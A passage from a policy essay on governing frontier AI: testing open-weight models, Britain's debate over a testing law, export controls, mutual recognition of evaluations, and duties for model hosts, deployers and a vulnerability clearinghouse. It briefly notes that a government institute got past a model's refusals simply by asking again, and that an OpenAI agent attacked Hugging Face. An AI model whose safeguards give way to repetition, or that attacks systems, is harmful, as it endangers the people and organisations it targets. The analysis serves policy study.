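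The delay therefore helps mainly if defenders have the closed model in the meantime. Even then, volunteer projects would struggle to keep up. At the rate maintainers patched flaws between May and November, clearing the backlog on Anthropic's dashboard would take almost four years. Some of those reports may be false alarms, but a 30-day review, or even a seven-month lag, won't be enough unless someone pays for the repairs.

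A gate could cover open-weight models from domestic developers too, but the American review reportedly doesn't so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Testers can ignore an open model's safeguards, measure what it does without them, and ask whether everyone should have that ability permanently. This answers a common objection, discussed in Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models*, that testing the safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

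*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a model's demonstrated safety and its risk in context, so that developers could share more capable models under the right conditions. This seems better than a single rule for all open models, because open models help defenders as well as attackers. A hospital can run one without sending data to anyone, and no developer or government can switch it off. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself while OpenAI's agent was attacking it. A strict American rule would also leave Chinese developers free to supply the open models that Americans use.

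### Britain's argument about access

Britain has one of the best government testing institutes but no law on frontier AI. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, so British politicians disagree about whether a law would protect the country or only antagonize the companies that supply its AI.

The case for a law comes largely from Parliament. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that UK AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company about safety. The committee called for legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The gaps it identified include missing powers to access models and halt their deployment, and inadequate safeguards for irreversible releases.

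On 4 December the chair of the technology committee also demanded urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption (PoliticsHome, *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair*, 2026). The next day Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said developers should give independent researchers access to models, including open-weight models, before commercial release.

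Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an international agreement first. On 30 November he told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He set out four principles, which appear in the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*:

- People should keep control of AI at every level, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
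- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
- AI should do good, which includes getting models to good actors and keeping them from bad ones.

Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on these ideas. The principles do not specify what would happen to a model that fails a check. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether developers would go along with them, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies and that some people there wanted governments to intervene.

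Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a testing law on 6 December. He feared that Britain could take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), British organisations mostly get advanced AI through foreign software subscriptions and cloud services, so a rule on suppliers could affect many industries at once.

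If a developer released a model everywhere except Britain, British hospitals would lose a defensive tool while attackers abroad could still use it against them. Byrne replies that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, just as it can for other foreign products. The EU's experience partly supports him, since OpenAI and Anthropic still sell there even though EU law requires testing and lets officials recall a model. But the EU is a much larger market than Britain, so it is harder for developers to abandon.

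Britain can also lose access without passing any law, as it did when the US suspended Fable 5 in June. How much a British law would add to that risk depends on its design. A duty to give UK AISI a model for a week, after which the developer may release it, would be a very small burden, particularly for a company that already does this voluntarily. A law that let officials delay a model indefinitely would give developers a much stronger reason to release in Britain last.

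The government may want more power than Reynolds's remarks suggest. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause would give ministers very broad discretion, which might put developers off more than a fixed testing duty would, because they couldn't predict what officials would ask for.

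### When another government controls the supply

Export controls put allies in a weak position because they have no say in them. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, so most other countries can't realistically train their own. It recommends a mix of negotiated access guarantees, running models on domestic computers, pooling resources with neighbours, and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* likewise recommends that Australia focus on influencing how the US shares its models.

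The fallback is mostly Chinese models, and China may restrict those too. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public, and China promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

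The American order in June cut off people who used a model over the internet, while the Chinese draft would not restrict that kind of use. But if a British bank wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers, where nobody in Beijing could see its data, the supplier might need a licence. The bank could keep any open model it had already downloaded, but that copy would become less useful each month as attackers got better models.

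Allies could also make testing less of a barrier to access by accepting each other's test results instead of repeating the work, an arrangement known as mutual recognition. A developer that had completed an American review would then have little reason to avoid releasing its model in Britain.

To recognise each other's test results, Britain and the US would need to use the same methods, down to the token budget and the number of attempts, and be able to inspect each other's evidence. They would also need a way to confirm that the model on sale is the version that was tested, and a rule on which updates require a new test. They wouldn't need the same threshold. The main obstacle now is that the US benchmark for covered frontier models is classified and the review is voluntary, so Britain may not be allowed to see a model's result, and the developer may not have submitted the model for testing.

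The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that the UK and US governments can at least agree on measurements. UK AISI and CAISI published one set of results, although Moonshot's hosting setup limited the tests they could run. Neither had to decide whether anyone should be allowed to use the model, which would have been harder to agree on.

Recognizing tests wouldn't protect an ally from a sudden export order. British and American officials had both tested Fable 5 before its launch. An access agreement would also need to require notice before a cut-off and continued service for places like hospitals, but a president might still ignore it.

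### Duties when nobody can withdraw the model

When regulators can't control a dangerous model, the useful rules are those for the people who run it and the systems it might attack.

Hosts, the companies that run models for other people, can influence how open models are used. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, which takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Few criminals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it. A government could require hosts to verify large customers, act on reports of attacks, and refuse to offer the public any copies with the safeguards removed. These rules would make attacks riskier and more expensive, though they would inconvenience some legitimate researchers and wouldn't stop anyone who used a smaller model or a host in a country with looser rules.

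Deployers decide what a model may do inside their own organisations. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that the organisation that authorises an action and bears its consequences should have the final say over it. For instance, a bank knows whether its AI agent has permission to change a payment system, but the model's developer doesn't. Wang wants a record of who approved each important action, on what assumptions and with what result, which the bank could still use if it changed supplier. He works for a company and is promoting a system from his own earlier paper, but his basic point is sound.

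Wang accepts that strong control over the release of frontier models is still justified, so his argument does not replace that control. It also works only for deployers who want to follow the rules. A criminal who runs an open model is also a deployer, but bears none of the hospital's losses. Approval records would help more with accidents, such as those caused by an agent with too much access, than with crimes.

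Software makers can reduce the harm from any model, wherever it comes from, by fixing flaws and shipping safer products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, will require makers of most connected products to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Applying the same duty to unpaid open-source maintainers would probably drive them away, so the companies that profit from their code should contribute money or staff.

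Operators of important systems have to install the patches, replace default passwords and keep old machines off the internet. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses like these, and concludes that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. OpenAI models have since found zero-days in real products, so that conclusion now looks too optimistic. Basic security still removes the easiest targets, but a water utility must also be able to detect intruders and run its pumps by hand.

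### The missing clearinghouse results

Executive Order 14409 ordered a clearinghouse for software flaws, which could help a great deal here. When several companies scan the same program with different models, its maintainers may receive the same bug five times, along with many false alarms. The clearinghouse could remove the duplicates, confirm which flaws are real, and send the worst ones to people who can fix them. It could do this whether the model that found the flaws was American, Chinese, open or closed.

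There is no good public evidence that the clearinghouse is working. The government doesn't seem to have published how many reports the clearinghouse has handled or how many fixes have resulted. The number of fixes matters most, because a clearinghouse that only forwarded reports faster would add to the maintainers' backlog. It would also hold a list of unpatched flaws that foreign intelligence services would want to steal.
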